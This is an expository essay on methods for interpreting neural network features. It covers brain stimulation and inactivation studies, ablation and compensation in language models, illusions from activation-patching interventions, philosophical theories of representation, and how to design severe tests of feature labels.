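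Most MT cells also respond to binocular disparity, which was irrelevant to the task. In two of the monkeys, the current had large effects at sites with weak disparity tuning and little or no effect at sites with strong disparity tuning. The correlations between disparity tuning and the size of the effect were −0.69 and −0.52. A poorer direction signal at the strongly tuned sites is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers found no relation between direction tuning and disparity tuning in 571 other recordings. These two monkeys apparently made little use of good information about direction at the strongly tuned sites.

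In the third monkey, disparity tuning made no difference to the effect. This monkey also had the lowest threshold, at 16.1% of dots moving together compared with 21.5% and 22.8% for the other two, perhaps because it used more cells. A tracking test on the cells would not have revealed this difference between the animals.

One of the first two monkeys later learned to judge depth, and the pattern reversed. Current now shifted its depth judgements at sites with strong disparity tuning and had little effect at the other sites. A claim that a model uses a feature should therefore name the task. A model might use its depth feature to answer "Which object is closer?" but not to write a caption.

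### Removing a feature

Stimulation tests whether activity is sufficient to change a percept, and inactivation tests whether it is necessary, as *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* explains. But if removing one part has no effect, another may have taken over its function. For example, *Methods matter* reports that permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus impairs rapid eye movements only temporarily, while damage to both causes lasting impairment.

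When silencing a brain area doesn't change behavior, it can be hard to tell whether the brain compensated for the loss or never used the area for the task. Cells in the parietal area LIP are active while a monkey decides which way dots are moving. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites experiments in which silencing LIP did not reduce the accuracy of these decisions, which suggests that the activity is feedback from elsewhere. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports deficits that the brain compensates for on two time scales, so an experimenter who measures at the wrong moment could miss them.

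Removing a part can also exaggerate its role. Hu and colleagues describe a zebra finch brain region that disrupts singing immediately when it is suddenly silenced, yet birds recover from permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that receive its signals.

Researchers often ablate a component of a network, which means replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer in a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of this kind of compensation to a step that rescales the activations, but found the overall effect noisy.

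Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation for much of it. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied these core neurons' signal in steps. At a dose λ of 1, the signal had its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguished true from false, and at −1 it had the value for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later unit to the correct answer followed a straight line,

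E = own + γλ.

Suppose "own" is 1 and γ is −3. Normally, the unit contributes −2, which counts against the correct answer. When the core signal is removed, the unit contributes +1, which counts in favour of it. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions need not hold for other units, because the researchers chose units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity.

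If a model has components that counteract its depth feature, ablating the feature also removes their counteracting effect. Accuracy may therefore drop only slightly even if the feature makes a large direct contribution.

### When the intervention creates the effect

Copying a feature's value from one input to another seems gentler than ablation. If the output changes accordingly, the model appears to use the feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong with a network small enough to check by hand. Its input x produces three hidden values, and these produce the output:

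hidden values: (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
output: 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The output normally comes entirely from h₃. Changing h₂ would also change the output, but h₂ is always 0. The value h₁ varies with x but does not affect the output. Copying the value of the direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 from an input of 5 to an input of 1 adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

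This direction would pass almost any test. Its activation is always x/√2, so it tracks x perfectly. Copying its value from another input changes the output to exactly what that input would produce. Setting the direction to zero leaves (x/2, −x/2, x) and makes the output 0, which also seems to confirm its role. Yet in normal operation no information reaches the output through h₁ or h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave some milk to", the model predicts "Mary". They trained directions to carry the order of the two names, then copied the values along those directions between sentences with opposite orders. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

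| Place in the model | Whole activation copied | Learned direction copied | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Main stream of activations after that layer | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The "disconnected part" is the part that, like h₁, has no effect through the next set of weights. The direction in the feed-forward layer depends heavily on it, but copying the whole layer has no such effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the intervention opened a pathway the model does not normally use, but they consider the direction in the main stream genuine.

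Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the same criterion would reject h₃. Without its disconnected part, h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect, so the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They think a well-supported case would reveal latent causal structure rather than an illusion.

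Their first point is a good reason not to rely on removing the disconnected part. Comparing the direction with the whole activation works better for GPT-2, but it would not reveal the problem in the small network, where copying all three hidden values also gives 5.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole activation at 18,221 places in six language models. At 16,489 of them, a direction trained to change the answer had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation. To a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Training that rewards a larger effect finds such parts. When they trained directions to match the whole activation's effect instead,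 most of the excess disappeared. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small.

These figures come from copying values between inputs, so they do not apply directly to amplifying a value, as in the write-back of depth. The same problem may still arise, because interventions often produce activations that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such activations are sometimes harmless and sometimes trigger hidden pathways, but does not settle how to distinguish the two cases.

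Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which interventions depended on them. On a task about pronouns, the simplest measures of how far an activation was from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Those interventions tended to look more natural than the others.

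A better method kept later neurons' activity within the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway caused unusual activity in individual neurons. When every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

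In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual single-neuron activity. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but the researchers had deliberately kept the directions they tested there away from the genuine signal. Hidden pathways therefore seem uncommon in ordinary use of these methods, although the check detects one kind poorly and may have missed it.

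Even a sound intervention shows only that a component matters. Hu and colleagues suggest establishing its role by deriving predictions that differ between candidate roles, including which later quantities should change and which should not. If the "depth" feature signals distance, raising it for one object should affect judgements of depth order and real size, but not judgements of which object is higher in the picture. Steering that is too strong, which may have disrupted the model in the experiment on reasoning features, would probably affect all three judgements.

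### Flies, small dark things or food

In 1959, Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark objects moving nearby. They suggested that these cells could detect insects, and people have called them "bug detectors" ever since. But frogs also snap at small dark pellets. A cue-conflict test would favour the label "small dark moving thing", which makes the cell's response to a pellet correct, whereas the same response would be an error if the cell represents flies or food.

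*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* raises the question of whether an image model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. It distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, which is what the vehicle stands for. Tracking tests measure what a vehicle responds to, and philosophers disagree about how much more is needed to determine its content.

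In 1981, Fred Dretske developed the view that a state represents whatever it carries information about. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, the cell's firing is equally good evidence of a fly and of a small dark moving thing. The equation from the beginning has the same ambiguity when lowness and nearness always occur together. Adding pellets to the pond separates being a fly from being small, dark and moving, but it creates what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a state represents everything that causes it, the cell represents "fly or pellet" and can never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with this problem.

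Teleosemantic theories, such as Ruth Millikan's from 1984, explain what a state represents by its function. The frog's cells survived natural selection because they helped frogs catch food, so a response to a pellet is an error. But every fly that fed a frog was also a small dark moving thing, and philosophers dispute whether the cells were selected for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things. In a network, training takes the place of selection. This works well for an image classifier's "cat" output, because the training labels define a correct response. It is less helpful for a hidden feature, because the labels don't define a correct response for it.

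A theory based on history also has trouble with systems that have no history. The standard example is Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance. The hand-built curve neurons in *Curve Circuits* are a real counterpart, since they respond much like the trained ones but were never trained. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Nicholas Shea answers that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he acts and learns from feedback.

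Other theories base a state's content on how later stages use it. The frog's bug detector helps trigger a snap of the tongue, and the frog swallows what it catches, which suggests "food". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects this approach with interventions on networks, in which researchers change an activation and observe the output. It adds that use alone often leaves several contents possible, and that theories increasingly combine use with information. Use and information can suggest different labels, as with the feature that responds to cat-related words but promotes "cute" and "lovely".

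*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the work of Jacqueline Harding, who in 2023 turned philosophical theories of representation into criteria for neural networks. Harding requires that a state carry the information, that the system use it, and that the state be able to misrepresent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* treats the possibility of error more as a check on a theory than as a way to discover content. It is still useful for labelling, because a researcher can write down before a test which responses would count as mistakes. Otherwise, it is too easy to excuse every failure of a "dog" feature as an error about dogs, or to widen the label until it covers them all.

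*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) bases its tests on a later list of Fodor's conditions for concepts. The tests used drawings in 18 classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of edge. The networks classified the drawings by the right properties and encoded each concept consistently across examples, and removing one concept left the others readable. The networks did less well on the causality test, which requires that removing a concept reduce accuracy to chance for labels that depend on it and leave accuracy unchanged for the rest. The removal method deleted only linearly encoded information, which may explain some of this failure.

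For most purposes, researchers can label a feature without first choosing a theory of content. The label "responds to low position, which the model uses as a sign of nearness" is longer than "depth", but it records what the experiments found and leaves the philosophical question open.

### Stimuli unlike anything in training

Failing a cue-conflict test may not show that a feature is mislabelled. Suppose that in every training image, the near objects were low and the low objects were near. Responding to distance, to height or to any mixture of the two would then have been equally useful, and which response the network learned would depend on accidents such as its starting weights. A conflict image therefore cannot show whether the feature "really" encodes distance or height, because training did not favour either one, and a pass would be as accidental as a failure. Strange images may also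 disrupt earlier layers, so a feature that works on ordinary images could fail the test because it receives inputs it would never normally get.

Ordinary images give a network some reason to separate distance from height, because the photographs that Zou and Marttinen used contain many exceptions to the usual link between them. These exceptions are also a good check on results from rendered scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better on photographed position conflicts than on rendered ones, so the rendered scenes exaggerated the problem for that model. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored below chance even on photographs, which unfamiliar images cannot explain.

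Where natural conflicts are rare, an experimenter can alter ordinary images gradually. If a "near" feature weakens as soon as a lamp is raised a few centimetres, the objection that the image is unnatural fails, because the lamp's height is still normal. If the feature weakens only once the lamp is upside down on the ceiling, the label may be fine for ordinary rooms. Ahmad and colleagues found a comparable boundary inside language models, where the response followed a straight line for doses within the natural range of activations but levelled off beyond it.

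Researchers can also vary the training data. Lovering and Pavlick made versions of their drawings in which each class had its own colour 5.6% (chance), 90%, 99% or 100% of the time. With 1,000 training images per class, the 99% version contains about ten exceptions per class, so the objection applies in full only to the 100% version. Comparing networks trained on the different versions would show how many exceptions it takes before a feature stops depending on colour.

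The remaining reply is that people use the label to predict how a model will behave on new inputs, some of which will differ from the training data. A depth network trained on pictures from cars may end up on a drone, where the camera tilts and objects low in the image are no longer reliably near. The feature will still respond to height in the image, whether or not this response arose by accident. If the network will only be used on pictures from cars, the objection is much stronger, and "near, in street scenes from a car" may be an accurate label.

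### Correlates that nobody has tested

There could always be another correlate that a researcher has not controlled. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, attributes this problem to the use of examples, because any set of examples fits more than one concept. For instance, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. Räz also applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best hypothesis on a list may still be false if the list leaves out the true one. The argument applies both to Network Dissection, which uses a fixed list of concepts, and to conflict tests, which can only reject the rival hypotheses that someone thought to include.

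The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing partly answers what a passed test establishes. She argues that a result supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have gone differently if the claim were false. To judge a label this way, we need to ask how each rival label would have done on the same test. For example, the direction for depth order in Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 99.0% of the 500 rendered position conflicts.

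| What the direction might follow | Correct answers expected | Evidence against it from the 99.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Low position | 0% | very strong |
| Apparent size | about 50% | very strong |
| Contrast, which fog and lighting may tie to distance | up to 100% | little or none |
| Distance, with a small effect of height | close to 100% | little or none |

The same result tests the label severely against two rivals but hardly at all against the other two. Reporting which rivals the test could have detected is more useful than reporting only "passed 500 conflict trials", which doesn't show this difference.

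When it is unclear whether a test could have detected a rival, a positive control can settle the question, as the planted pathways did for Liu and Chen. For a depth test, one could construct artificial features of the form r = n + b·l, where n is nearness and l is lowness, as before, and run them through the whole procedure. If features with b = 0.3 usually pass, then a pass for the real feature does not rule out a height effect of that size.

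Rival explanations that nobody has named are harder to rule out. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, and quotes a slogan from population biology, "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". The independence of the tests matters more than their number. A feature that tracks contrast could pass ten tests for distance if they all used rendered scenes with the same fog. If the feature also responds to distance in evenly lit scenes, in photographs and in pictures where texture is the only cue, an unknown correlate could explain the results only if it accompanied distance in all of them. Vision scientists have spent more than a century listing the cues to depth, so probably few such correlates remain unknown. Nobody has a comparable list for reasoning or honesty, so a feature with one of those labels could pass many tests while tracking a habit of phrasing that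 all the test texts share.
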